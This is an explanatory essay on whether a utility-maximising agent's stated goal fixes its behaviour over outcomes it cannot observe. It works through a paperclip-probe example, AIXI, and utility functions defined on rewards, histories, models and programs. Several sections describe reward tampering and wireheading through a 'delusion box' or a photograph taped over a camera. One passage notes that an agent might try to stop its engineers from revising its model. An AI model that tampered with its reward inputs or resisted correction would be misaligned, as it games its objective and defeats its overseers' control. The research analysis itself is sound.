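# Specifying a Utility-Maximising Agent's Goal over Facts It Cannot Observe

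## The question and the example used throughout

A paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical artificial agent whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used the example to argue that a machine far more intelligent than people need not share any human motive. Its only goal could be arbitrary, and a machine with the sole goal of maximising paperclips might turn the earth, and later much of space, into paperclip factories. According to a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first mentioned the example on a mailing list for futurists. The same entry reports that many readers take the story to be about people giving a machine the wrong goal, but Yudkowsky says he had in mind a machine whose internal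 processes converge on a goal that nobody gave it.

Suppose neither of these things goes wrong. Somebody wants paperclips, says so, and builds an agent that pursues them competently. The agent may still be able to bring about paperclips in places it can never observe. Does the instruction to maximise paperclips determine how it treats those places? If not, whoever builds the agent decides this in some other way, perhaps without noticing.

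### From an instruction to a working agent

The usual definition of the paperclip maximiser mentions the agent's beliefs. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an agent that takes whichever action "it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips". The agent does not know how many paperclips an action would produce, so it acts on an estimate. "Believes" is shorthand for the probabilities that go into that estimate.

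The same entry gives a more exact version, in which the agent's utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The blogger jessicata (2023) gives a simpler version in *Non-superintelligent paperclip maximizers are normal*, where utility is proportional to the number of paperclips in the universe. The simpler version is enough here if we assume that all paperclips last equally long. Both versions count every paperclip, whether or not the agent ever sees it.

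The *objective* is what the agent is meant to maximise, stated in words or as a utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. A *world model* is the agent's internal description of how the world works and what it contains. An agent that is unsure about the world considers several candidate models, called *hypotheses*. The *prior* is the set of weights the agent gives its hypotheses before it has any evidence. The *implementation* is everything beyond the stated objective that someone must specify before the agent can run: the prior and the world model, a rule for picking out the paperclips within that model, and a decision rule that turns all of this into an action.

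The decision rule for an expected utility maximiser is to take the action *a* with the highest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ_H P(H | *e*) × U(w(*a*, H))

In the formula, H is a hypothesis, and w(*a*, H) is the complete history of the world that would come about if the agent did *a* and H were true. U is the utility function, so U(w(*a*, H)) is the number of paperclips in that history. If H leaves some things to chance, U(w(*a*, H)) stands for the average over the ways things could turn out. P(H | *e*) is the probability that the agent gives to H after taking account of its evidence *e*. The agent gets this probability by starting from the prior and shifting weight from hypotheses that predicted the evidence badly to those that predicted it well. Σ_H means multiplying P(H | *e*) by U(w(*a*, H)) for every hypothesis and adding up the results. The total, EU(*a*), is the expected utility of the action.

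Only U comes from the objective. The list of hypotheses, the histories they predict and the probabilities come from the implementation or evidence.

### The sealed probe

An agent has enough wire for one of two projects. It can make 10 paperclips on the bench in front of it, or it can load the wire and some machinery into a sealed probe and launch the probe past a horizon from which no signal ever returns. The agent considers two hypotheses about what lies past the horizon. Under H1, space continues there as it does everywhere else, and the probe finds material and makes 100 paperclips. Under H2, nothing exists there, and the probe makes none.

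| | H1: space continues | H2: nothing exists there |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips in view | 10 | 10 |
| Launch the probe | 100 | 0 |

H1 and H2 are *observationally equivalent*, meaning they predict the same observations for every course of action. Under either hypothesis, the agent sees 10 paperclips if it stays at the bench, and if it launches the probe, it watches the probe leave and then sees nothing more of it. So no evidence the agent could gather will shift the odds between H1 and H2.

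Let *p* be the agent's probability for H1, so its probability for H2 is 1 − *p*. The expected utility of staying at the bench is 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10, and the expected utility of launching is 100*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 100*p*. The agent therefore launches exactly when *p* exceeds 0.1. At 0.1 the two actions tie, and the agent stays at the bench. The threshold is the ratio of the bench payoff to the launch payoff under H1, here 10/100. If the probe could make 1,000 paperclips under H1, the threshold would fall to 0.01, and if it could make only 20, the threshold would rise to 0.5.

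Now suppose that two engineers each build such an agent, with the same objective and the same evidence, but one agent assigns H1 a probability of 0.09 and the other 0.11. The first agent expects 9 paperclips from launching the probe, so it stays at the bench. The second expects 11, so it launches. If H1 is true, the first agent has given up 90 paperclips, and if H2 is true, the second has wasted 10. Whichever agent chose wrongly will never find out, and neither will its engineer if the engineer is on the same side of the horizon.

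An earlier version of the example appears in Yudkowsky (2008), *Belief in the Implied Invisible*. He imagines launching a spaceship at nearly the speed of light towards a distant supercluster of galaxies. By the time the ship arrives and its passengers found a colony, the accelerating expansion of the universe will prevent them from ever sending a message back. He asks whether the colony is worth the effort for the sake of the people who will live there, or whether the ship will "blip out of existence" on the way. The choice has the same structure as in the probe example, with happy colonists in place of paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks the ship plainly goes on existing, because the best-tested laws of physics imply that it does. His reasons bear on what probability an agent should give to H1, which is a question about priors.

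A reader commenting on the essay questioned the point of arguing about whether the universe continues beyond what can affect us or be affected by us, since people on both sides expect exactly the same experiences. They do, but they may still act differently. An agent with *p* = 0.05 and an agent with *p* = 0.5 expect to see the same things after any given action, yet one launches and the other doesn't. Another commenter described a machine that tortures a person inside a black box for fifty years and then automatically destroys all the evidence. The commenter considers the torture bad even though nobody outside the box will ever observe it. Anyone who agrees already cares about some outcomes that nobody outside the box will see. An agent whose utility function counts every paperclip in the universe likewise cares about outcomes it will not see. An engineer could instead give an agent a different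 utility function that counts only the paperclips it sees, and the word "paperclips" in the instruction is consistent with both.

### How well hidden an outcome is

Most of what an agent doesn't know when it chooses is much less troublesome than the probe. Suppose it leaves a machine running overnight and will see the tray of finished paperclips in the morning. The number of paperclips in the tray is *not yet observed*. The agent will learn it without taking any special step, and can correct a poor estimate before choosing again the next night.

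Other outcomes can be observed only by using up resources. In a variant of the example, the horizon lets a small capsule back through, but fitting the capsule uses up the wire for one paperclip. The agent can then find out what the probe did, but must decide whether the knowledge is worth a paperclip. This requires no new principle, since fitting the capsule is another action with its own expected utility. It is worth doing if the knowledge is likely enough to improve later choices, for example when there are more probes to launch.

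The original probe's output is *never observable*, meaning that no action open to the agent could ever reveal it. Great distance is one possible cause, but not the only one. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky (2012) gives the example of a claim that on one day in March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. He calls the claim meaningful and false, even though it has no consequences that anyone will ever be able to test. He also calls it "true, but not testable" that a spaceship does not suddenly vanish when it crosses the cosmological horizon.

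These grades depend on what the agent can do as well as on where the outcome lies. An outcome that is out of reach for an agent with a slow ship may be merely hard to check for one with a fast ship. An agent may also be unsure which grade it faces. If it gives even a small probability to a signal leaking back across the horizon, it has a reason to keep a receiver on. The sealed probe example rules this out by stipulation, to isolate the cases where learning cannot help.

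### What it could mean for the objective to fix behaviour

The claim that the objective fixes what the agent does may mean several things, and the probe shows where these meanings differ.

The weakest claim is that the objective ranks fully described worlds. Given one complete history with 100 paperclips beyond the horizon and another with 10 on the bench, the utility function ranks the history with 100 higher, even though nobody will ever see them. This claim is correct, but it assumes that there is a settled way to recognise a paperclip in the description of a world, and that the totals are finite.

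A stronger claim is that the objective fixes the agent's choices *given its beliefs*. According to LessWrong, the core of the idea is that once the agent has evaluated the consequences of two actions, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. This is also true in the example. At *p* = 0.3, the expected value of launching is 30 paperclips, against 10 for staying at the bench, so the agent launches. The claim depends on the decision rule, because an agent that judged each action by its worst possible result would stay at the bench for every *p* below 1.

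The strongest claim, that the objective fixes choices by itself, fails in the probe example, where the two engineers' agents share an objective but behave differently. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter explicitly acknowledges this gap. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), he writes that decision theory solves the problem of rational action in an uncertain world if the true prior probabilities are known. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he lists the expected utility principle among partial specifications of an agent, along with Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open.

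The agent must choose whether to launch the probe without knowing whether H1 or H2 is true. A defender of the strongest claim could reply that "maximise paperclips" refers to the real number of paperclips, whatever the agent believes, so the objective still singles out an action: launch if H1 is true, and stay at the bench if H2 is. An onlooker who knew everything could judge the agent's choice by that standard, but the agent can't use it to choose. Requiring the agent to have accurate beliefs doesn't help with the probe either, because two agents with different priors could watch the same sky forever and still disagree exactly as much as they did on the first day. That requirement has some force for the overnight tray, where both agents see the same trays fill and their estimates converge as long as neither ruled out the truth at the start. For outcomes of that kind, an objective together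 with plenty of data comes close to determining the choice.

### AIXI, a fully specified agent

Hutter's own proposal for filling the gap is AIXI, an idealised agent that knows the world only through a channel. In each cycle it sends an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing what it receives. Before it has any evidence, it weights each program by length, halving the weight for every extra bit. This weighting is the *universal prior*, and the programming language used to measure length is the *reference machine*. AIXI discards a program once its output contradicts the *interaction history*, the full record of actions and observations so far. To choose an action, it considers every possible sequence of actions and observations until the end of its lifetime, adds up the reward along each, averages these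 totals using the weights of the surviving programs, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest average. It needs no separate instruction to explore because, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency*, caring about future reward can already make it seek out information. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but some algorithms approximate it.

Hutter describes AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined". He achieves this by supplying what the partial specifications leave out. The formula fixes a prior, but the user must still pick a reference machine and a lifetime. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, points out that tasks without an end have no uniquely best way to weigh near rewards against distant ones, so someone must choose that too. The report also explains that AIXI is optimal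 in the sense that no other agent collects more reward *on average*, with each environment weighted by the universal prior, though another agent may collect more in a particular environment.

AIXI as defined is not a paperclip maximiser, however, because its reward arrives through the same channel as its observations. Suppose its engineers give it one point of reward for each paperclip that appears in front of its camera. Making 10 paperclips on the bench then earns it 10 points, and launching the probe earns it none under either H1 or H2, so AIXI stays at the bench even if it is almost certain of H1. For AIXI to take account of the 100 paperclips past the horizon, its engineers would have to replace the reward with a utility function that applies to the programs themselves, including the parts of the worlds they describe that AIXI never observes.

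## Choosing what the utility function is defined on

AIXI ignores the probe because of the *domain* of its utility function, the set of things the function assigns numbers to. An engineer could define a utility function that counts paperclips on a stream of rewards, the record of the agent's actions and observations, the agent's learned model of the world, or the program the agent supposes the world runs on.

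These designs can share one planning procedure, more or less. Let *h* be a complete interaction history, made up of actions *a* and observations *o* up to the last step *m*, and let *k* be the current step. The agent gives every possible history a score S(h) and chooses its next action by

argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{o_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m} S(h)

The formula takes a maximum wherever the agent chooses and a sum wherever the world responds, and "argmax" selects the action with the highest total. Changing what the utility function is defined on changes only S(h).

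### A reward signal

For AIXI, the score is

S(h) = [r(o_k) + … + r(o_m)] × W(h), where W(h) = Σ_{q fits h} 2^−ℓ(q)

Here r(o) is the reward contained in observation *o*, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. A program fits *h* if, given the actions in *h*, it outputs exactly the observations in *h*. W(h) is the total prior weight of the programs that fit *h*.

An engineer who wanted AIXI to launch the probe could add a device that gives AIXI 30 points whenever a probe leaves. But AIXI would then be acting on the engineer's guess about what probes achieve, and it would keep launching empty probes if those also earned points.

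### The delusion box

Rewards that come in through the senses have a worse fault, which is that the agent may be able to tamper with them. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), describe a *delusion box*, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. Observations from the outside world pass through the box before they reach the agent. Each action combines an ordinary action on the world with a small program for the box to run on the observations. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but an agent whose rewards range from 0 to 1 can program it to report a reward of 1 at every step.

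The agent may be unsure whether it has such a box. Let *d* be its probability that it does, and let r̄ be the average reward it could earn without using the box. Trying to use the box is worth at least *d*, since the agent gets the full reward of 1 if the box exists and can't get less than 0 if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone is worth at most *d* × r̄ + (1 − *d*), which assumes that the agent would earn full reward in any world without a box. So the agent will use the box once *d* exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. This threshold is about 0.67 if the agent could earn 0.5 without using the box, and about 0.91 if it could earn 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for *d* to pass the threshold, and they offer the result as an argument rather than a full proof.

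*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares the delusion box to a 1950s experiment in which a rat pushed a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. That experiment gave this kind of behaviour its usual name, *wireheading*.

The paperclip agent can tape a photograph of 1,000 paperclips over its camera and collect 1,000 points, whereas making real paperclips would earn it 10. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse a very similar case in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent moves around a grid world and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, but it can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a particular square. They note that if the agent also steers by the observations that determine its reward, it may need them to stay accurate, which discourages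 tampering. If the reward comes from a separate sensor, the agent can fool that sensor and still see where it is going.

Replacing the reward with a goal defined on observations doesn't necessarily help. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent with such a goal, for which each step of delay halves the value of success. If faking the right observations with the delusion box takes 3 steps and reaching the goal takes 10, the agent will use the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds 2^(3−10), or about 0.8%.

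### The interaction history

In *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), a LessWrong user writing as Anja replaced AIXI's sum of rewards with a single utility for the whole interaction history, so that

S(h) = U(h) × W(h)

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) formulated a general class of utility functions for agents of this kind and defined optimal policies for them. In this formulation, U can depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. For instance, the engineer can give no credit for paperclips that appear after the agent tapes something over its camera.

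Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a reply to Anja's post, objects that such a rule would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any gap in it. A perfect rule often exists. Everitt and colleagues point out that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, rewarding the agent only until it deviates from that policy will prevent tampering. In their grid world, this means rewarding the agent for taking one step up, walking to the right and then stopping. But an engineer who can write down the right policy in that much detail could program it directly, without a utility function.

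Some history-based utility functions also avoid leading the agent to the delusion box. Ring and Orseau's *knowledge-seeking agent* gets more utility the less probable it considered its history beforehand. They argue that such an agent won't use the box consistently, because observations it wrote itself can't rule out any more hypotheses about the outside world.

A history-based agent that launches the probe has the same history under H1 and H2, so U must give that history a single number. If the engineer counts only the paperclips that appear in the observations, that number is 0 and the agent stays at the bench. If the engineer assigns any number above 10, the agent launches the probe. The engineer cannot determine from the history which number is right.

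### Variables in a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes that an artificial agent first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from that model. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of his sight. He is confident that they are in the kitchen and, since he can't hear them, believes they are resting. He cares whether they are happy, and he judges this from his mental model rather than from anything he can see at that moment.

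The agent considers programs that may include random choices, and adopts the single program q0 that best combines a high prior with a good fit to the history. Even then it won't know everything about the inside of q0. Let *z* be one possible history of the program's internal states. The utility of an interaction history is an average over these:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q0) × u_{q0}(h, z)

The agent plans with u(h) in the role of U(h), using probabilities from q0 and discounting later steps.

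Hibbard's main example is a tiny world with three true-or-false variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. With probability 0.99, the new *s* is true if exactly one of the old *r* and *v* was true, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01, it is the opposite. The agent sees *s* and *v* but never *r*, and it scores 1 point whenever its guess matches *r*. It also has a delusion box, a switch that replaces its view of *s* and *v* with any values the agent chooses.

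The agent first has to discover that *r* exists. Its observations usually repeat in a seven-step cycle, apart from occasional random flips. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track a position in that cycle. If the agent turns on the switch for a while and then turns it off, the cycle usually resumes where it should be, so something the agent cannot see must have been tracking the position. Hibbard argues that the simplest model that explains these observations has exactly one unseen variable. He includes a short program that checks 1,458 alternative sets of rules, and only the true rules and a version of them with two inputs swapped reproduce the pattern.

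The engineer wrote the utility function before the agent had learned anything, and described *r* only as the variable that the agent doesn't observe. Once the agent has a model, it can find the variable that fits this description. (Doing the same for paperclips is much harder, and a later section discusses it.) The expected score at each step is then the probability that the agent's guess about *r* is right. An agent with no information would score 0.5 on average. An agent that watches *s* always knows the present value of *r*, because *r* is the previous value of *s*. If it turned on the delusion switch, it would have to work from memory, and the random flips would gradually make its calculations less accurate. After 100 steps it would guess correctly only about two-thirds of the time, so it leaves the switch off. In a second example, where the agent has to predict a variable that it can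 see, the average score is 0.875 with the switch off and 0.5 with it on.

Hibbard acknowledges that he gives examples rather than a general proof, and that his argument needs a world that stays somewhat unpredictable. In a deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would lose nothing by blinding itself. The argument also requires the agent's model to be accurate. In his later note, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

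The probe example shows two further difficulties. First, suppose that H1 and H2 are separate programs, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The agent adopts only the most probable program, H2, and calculates as if it were certain. It expects nothing from the launch and stays at the bench, although an expected utility maximiser with the same probabilities would launch. The two agents choose differently whenever *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Second, the agent's choice depends on how the engineer represents the uncertainty. If the agent instead has a single program containing a random choice, in which space continues with probability 0.3, the formula averages over both possibilities and gives the launch a value of 30, so the agent launches.

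The other difficulty is that the model may not describe anything beyond the horizon. Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations only rewards representing things that some possible observation could reveal. Keeping track of Hibbard's dogs while they are in the kitchen improves the model's predictions, because they will eventually wander back out, but keeping track of paperclips beyond the horizon does not. If the agent's model leaves those paperclips out, the utility function cannot count them, and the agent stays at the bench.

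### The program itself

Mennen himself proposes applying the utility function directly to the programs. He reasons that everything that happens follows from the agent's actions and the program the world runs on, so these two should be the inputs to U.

AIXI's formula seems to have no place for such a function, because by the time it multiplies rewards by W(h), it has already added together all the programs that fit the history. Mennen writes the sum out in full and moves the reward inside it. AIXI's score then becomes Σ_{q fits h} [r(o_k) + … + r(o_m)] × 2^−ℓ(q), which has the same value as before. Now each program has its own term, and he can replace the rewards with a utility that differs from program to program:

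S(h) = Σ_{q fits h} U(q, a_1…a_m) × 2^−ℓ(q)

In the probe example, suppose there is one program for H1 and one for H2. Both fit the history in which the agent launches and then sees nothing, but U can now assign the launch 100 under the H1 program and 0 under the H2 program. The agent then chooses as in the original example, with programs as the hypotheses, and launches if the programs' weights give H1 a probability of 0.3.

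Mennen assumes that U is bounded above and below, since otherwise the sum might not converge. A count of paperclips has no upper bound. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined under certain assumptions, one of which de Blanc admits may not be plausible. The probe example avoids this problem because no outcome in it has more than 100 paperclips.

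An agent with no last step raises a separate problem, because U then needs an endless sequence of actions as its input. In Mennen's example, an agent can either wait or act. If it first acts at step *n*, it gets a utility of 1 − 1/*n*, and if it never acts, it gets 0. Waiting one more step always looks slightly better, so the agent waits forever and gets 0. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser might never make any paperclips if it could always improve its factory a little more first. Mennen's remedy is to require that as plans agree with an endless plan for longer and longer before departing from it, their utilities approach the utility of the endless plan.

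### Whether this agent would still cheat

Mennen says there is "no danger of the agent wireheading" under his formula. The taped photograph is a good test of this claim. Suppose the agent has time for only one project, *p* is 0.3, and taping the photograph produces no paperclips.

| Action | Reward for paperclips on camera | Utility defined on programs |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips at the bench | 10 | 10 |
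| Launch the probe | 0 | 30 |
| Tape up a photograph of 1,000 paperclips | 1,000 | 0 |

Mennen is right that, in this case, the reward agent would tape the photograph over the camera lens, while Mennen's agent would launch the probe. The photograph changes what the agent will observe, but the utility function U is defined on the program and the actions. The program describes a bench with no paperclips on it and a camera with a picture over the lens.

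In the comments on Mennen's post, Anja argues that his version solves wireheading only if the engineer can specify which combinations of program and action involve a delusion box, so that U evaluates them correctly. She considers this the same problem "just phrased differently". Mennen replies that AIXI already handles the difficult cases, because it considers both the program in which something really happens and the program that merely sends the agent the same observations.

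His reply shows that the agent has the right hypotheses available, but not that U gives them the right values. Suppose the engineer's rule for recognising paperclips in a program also counts detailed images of them. U then gives the photograph 1,000, and the agent goes back to taping. It can't alter the calculation of U, but it can choose its actions so that the program contains whatever the rule wrongly counts as paperclips. Mennen writes that all U has to do is work out everything that happens in a program and how desirable it is. Anja is really objecting to how much that requires. Still, Mennen's formula means the engineer only has to get the recognition of paperclips right, and no longer has to think of every way an agent might deceive its own camera.

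The result also depends on the prior. Some programs describe worlds in which taping up a photograph brings the pictured paperclips into existence somewhere. If the agent gives these programs a combined probability of *w*, taping is worth 1,000*w*, which beats the probe when *w* is above 0.03. No sensible prior would put *w* that high, but a photograph of a million paperclips would lower the threshold to 0.00003.

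Hibbard proves that an agent won't replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy, provided that nothing in its environment can read or change its program and that it modifies itself only for a definite improvement. The agent judges the change by its present utility function, and by that standard a future self that pursues something else does no better.

### Averaging over what the agent cannot see

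For any agent with a utility function defined on programs, there is an agent with a utility function defined on histories that behaves in exactly the same way, even though the first seems to care about the world and the second about its own record.

Let O be everything the agent will observe, A everything it will do, and L the latent variables, which are the quantities in its world model that it infers and never observes. Suppose its utility function U(O, A, L) depends on all of them. For a fixed course of action A, the expected utility is

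Σ_O Σ_L P(O, L | A) × U(O, A, L)

The probability of O and L together equals the probability of O multiplied by the probability of L given O, so the sum can be regrouped:

Σ_O P(O | A) × [Σ_L P(L | O, A) × U(O, A, L)]

The part in square brackets is an average over L, so it depends only on the observations and actions. Call it u′:

u′(O, A) = E[U | O, A]

An agent that maximises the expected value of u′ gets the same total as the original agent for A and for every other course of action. The two agents therefore rank their options identically and choose the same actions. This remains true when the agent can adjust its plans along the way, because it can base later actions only on what it has observed. Averaging over the latent variables early therefore discards no information it could have used.

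For the probe at *p* = 0.3, this gives:

- u′(stays at the bench, sees 10 paperclips) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 10
- u′(launches, sees nothing more) = 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30

An agent with u′ needs no beliefs about the far side of the horizon. It simply values a history in which it launches a probe at 30 and a history in which it makes 10 paperclips at 10. It launches, just like the agent that cares about paperclips it will never see. (Whether somebody watching could tell the two apart is a question for later.)

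Anja and Mennen work out the same result for programs in the comments on Mennen's post. She points out that his utility function is a special case of hers, he notices that her conversion leaves out the weights, and they agree on a corrected version. In the notation used here, it is

U(h) = [Σ_{q fits h} U(q, a_1…a_m) × 2^−ℓ(q)] / W(h)

Multiplying this by W(h) gives exactly Mennen's score. Hibbard's formula has the same form, since it averages over the model's internal states and leaves a number that depends only on *h*.

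The conversion also answers Mennen's complaint that nobody knew how to write a perfect rule against wireheading into a history-based utility function. Applying the conversion to his own utility function produces such a rule. The history in which the agent tapes up a photograph and then sees 1,000 paperclips gets a value near 0, because programs with no paperclips carry nearly all the weight among those that fit the history. Ring and Orseau's agents fall for the delusion box partly because their utilities depend on observations but not on the actions that produced them. Hibbard makes this point when he explains why his result doesn't contradict theirs.

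### When the world model changes

The 30 in u′ is 100 multiplied by 0.3, so it combines a value for paperclips with a probability for H1. Nobody can separate the two by looking at the 30 alone.

Ordinary learning causes no trouble, because u′ already has a value for every possible history, calculated with the probabilities the agent would hold after that history. If the horizon let a capsule back through, the history in which the capsule brings good news would have a high value from the start. The two agents behave differently when somebody changes the probabilities for a reason other than a new observation, such as to fix an error in the physics, add a hypothesis that nobody had thought of, or replace the prior.

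Suppose the engineers discover a bug and correct *p* from 0.3 to 0.05. The agent with U now expects 5 paperclips from a launch and stays at the bench. The agent with u′ still values the launch at 30, so it launches. If the correction instead raises *p* to 0.6, and each agent has enough wire to make 40 paperclips at the bench, the agent with U expects 60 from the probe and launches, while the agent with u′ still values the launch at 30 and stays. The engineers could recalculate u′, but only if they had kept U and the model of the far side of the horizon, which u′ had seemed to make unnecessary.

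An agent whose utility function is defined on latent variables can go wrong when its model is revised. Everitt and colleagues describe a model that represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and a later model that represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If a fixed utility function takes these numbers as its input, the agent will start doing the opposite of what it did before, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent its engineers from updating its model. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that plans as though it will always use its current model has no such incentive, provided that its reward function stays fixed and nothing outside the agent responds directly to the model. To keep the advantage of defining utility on latent variables, the engineers have to make sure after every revision that the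 utility function still refers to the same things.

In the earlier example, two agents with the same U made different choices because *p* was 0.09 for one and 0.11 for the other. If both instead had u′, with the value 30 for a launch, both would launch, because they agree about what they will observe. The objective alone would then determine what the agent does with the probe, but only because an engineer chose 0.3 and built it into the objective.

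### Whether there are only two options

Some critics of hand-written utility functions argue that an engineer who writes one to value paperclips can define it only on the agent's observations or on the agent's estimate of the state of the world, and that neither works. A function defined on observations would give no value to paperclips the agent can't currently see, so the agent would spend its time watching the ones it has. The function would also break if the agent gained or lost a sensor. A function defined on the agent's estimate of the world could value paperclips that are out of view, but it would break when the agent reorganised its internal representations. To write it in advance, the engineer would also have to understand how a future system, more intelligent than its makers, will represent the world. The critics conclude that agents will have to learn their utility functions from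 examples.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes four possible domains for a utility function, which are states of the environment, internal states of the agent, observations and actions, and it also allows combinations of them. In one of its examples, a paperclip maximiser can affect the world only through a computer, observing a monitor and acting with a keyboard and mouse. Its utility is still the number of paperclips in the environment, whose possible states are all the ways the universe could be.

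The objection about looking away applies only to a function of the *current* observation. A function of the whole history can assign utility to 10 paperclips that the agent made yesterday and hasn't seen since, and u′ does this automatically if paperclips persist in the world model.

A machine can calculate only with a representation of the universe, not with the universe itself. Hibbard accepts this when he says that computing utility from the actual state of the environment would be ideal but is impossible. A defender of the short list could cite this limit, but it still matters a great deal how the agent uses its representation. Suppose the agent could edit its memory so that its estimate of the number of paperclips read 1,000. If its utility is the figure that its estimate will show, the edit is worth 1,000. If it uses its present model to predict the effects of the edit, and counts the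 paperclips in the predicted world, the edit is worth nothing. Both agents calculate from their internal states, but only the first has a reason to deceive itself. Similarly, when *p* is 0.3, an agent with a single best estimate of the world stays at the bench, while an agent that averages over its hypotheses launches.

The objection about changing representations still applies to Hibbard's agent and to Mennen's. Hibbard's utility function has to identify its variables in a model that the agent hasn't learned yet. Mennen's U has to identify paperclips in every program that fits the agent's observations, however that program represents paperclips.

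## Valuing outcomes that an experiment could reveal

An engineer can define paperclips by the results of experiments, so that the goal keeps its meaning when the agent's world model changes. Any world model has to predict what the agent would see if it opened a closed box, however the model represents the inside, so a goal defined by what the agent would see still applies under a new model. The paperclips in the box count even if the agent never opens it, as long as there is some way to check, even a difficult one.

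### The price of looking

Suppose an agent has been feeding wire into a closed box that contains a paperclip machine. A batch of wire makes 20 paperclips in the box if the machine works and none if it has jammed. The agent could instead use the same wire to make 10 paperclips on the bench. It has one batch left and assigns probability *b* = 0.6 to the machine working. Opening the box shows whether the machine has jammed but reduces the paperclip total by 1.

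If the agent doesn't open the box, it expects 20 × 0.6 = 12 paperclips from filling it and 10 from the bench, so it fills the box. If it opens the box first, it can choose the better option in either case. It then expects 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 15 paperclips, after subtracting the 1 it gives up to look. This is 3 more than it expects without looking, so it opens the box.

Looking helps only when it changes the agent's decision. With probability 0.4 the machine has jammed and the agent saves 10 paperclips by moving to the bench, so looking gains 4 paperclips on average. More generally, the average gain is 10(1 − *b*) if the agent would otherwise have filled the box, and 10*b* if it would otherwise have used the bench. If opening the box means giving up 1 paperclip, the agent opens it when *b* is between 0.1 and 0.9. Outside that range, the agent is already sure enough that looking would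 gain less than 1 paperclip on average.

The gain grows with the number of batches left, because the agent can use what it learns from one look for all of them. Suppose opening the box also wrecks 10 paperclips that a working machine has already made inside. The expected loss from looking rises to 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7, which is more than the gain from one batch but less than the gain of 8 from two. Suppose instead that the window is so dirty that a look shows anything only one time in twenty. The gain per batch falls to 0.2, so the agent needs more than five batches left for one look to be worth the original loss of 1.

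### Why Kosoy stops defining reward on the history

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy (2019) studies agents that care about things they don't directly perceive. Her first example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. Alice will probably never see the result, but somebody could measure it.

An engineer could replace the unseen reward with its expected value given the history, as u′ does for the probe. Kosoy confirms that this leaves expected utility unchanged. But it changes *regret*, the gap between what the agent gets and what an agent that knew the true environment from the start would get. Kosoy uses the average of this gap over the prior to measure how well an agent learns.

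In the sealed probe example with *p* = 0.3, an informed agent would launch if H1 is true and stay at the bench if H2 is, making 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37 paperclips on average. The actual agent launches and makes 30 on average, so its regret is 7. With u′, a launch is worth 30 whichever hypothesis is true, even to the informed agent, so the regret is 0 and no longer includes the 7 paperclips lost through ignorance.

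Kosoy therefore keeps the true reward, but an agent may then be unable to learn which actions earn it. In her simplest example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions and always receives the same observation. Under one hypothesis, the first action leads to a state worth 1 and the second to a state worth 0. Under the other hypothesis, the values are swapped. The starting state is worth 0.5. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before and the hypotheses are equally likely, an agent that knows which hypothesis is true gets a total of 9.5, while an agent that doesn't know has an expected total of 5 whatever it does. No mistake is irreversible, because the agent can switch actions at any time, but it never finds out which action is better.

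She attributes this to the reward function, which gives different values to two states that have no observable difference. Alice would be in the same position if she cared about the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster that had no effect on the world.

### Instrumental reward functions

Kosoy's remedy is to attach rewards to *instrumental states*. An instrumental state specifies the probability of every observation after every action, and the instrumental state that follows each result. It therefore describes everything that would happen to the agent from now on, for every way it might behave. Kosoy proves that if two instrumental states give the same probabilities of observations under every policy, they are the same state. Her framework therefore cannot assign different rewards to two situations that no experiment can tell apart.

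An *instrumental reward function* R assigns a number to each instrumental state, and Kosoy defines it in two ways. The first definition requires R to be continuous and affine. Continuity means that if two states behave alike for long enough, their rewards are nearly equal. Affine means that for any states μ and ν and any probability λ,

R(λμ + (1 − λ)ν) = λR(μ) + (1 − λ)R(ν)

so a mixture of two states is worth the average of their values.

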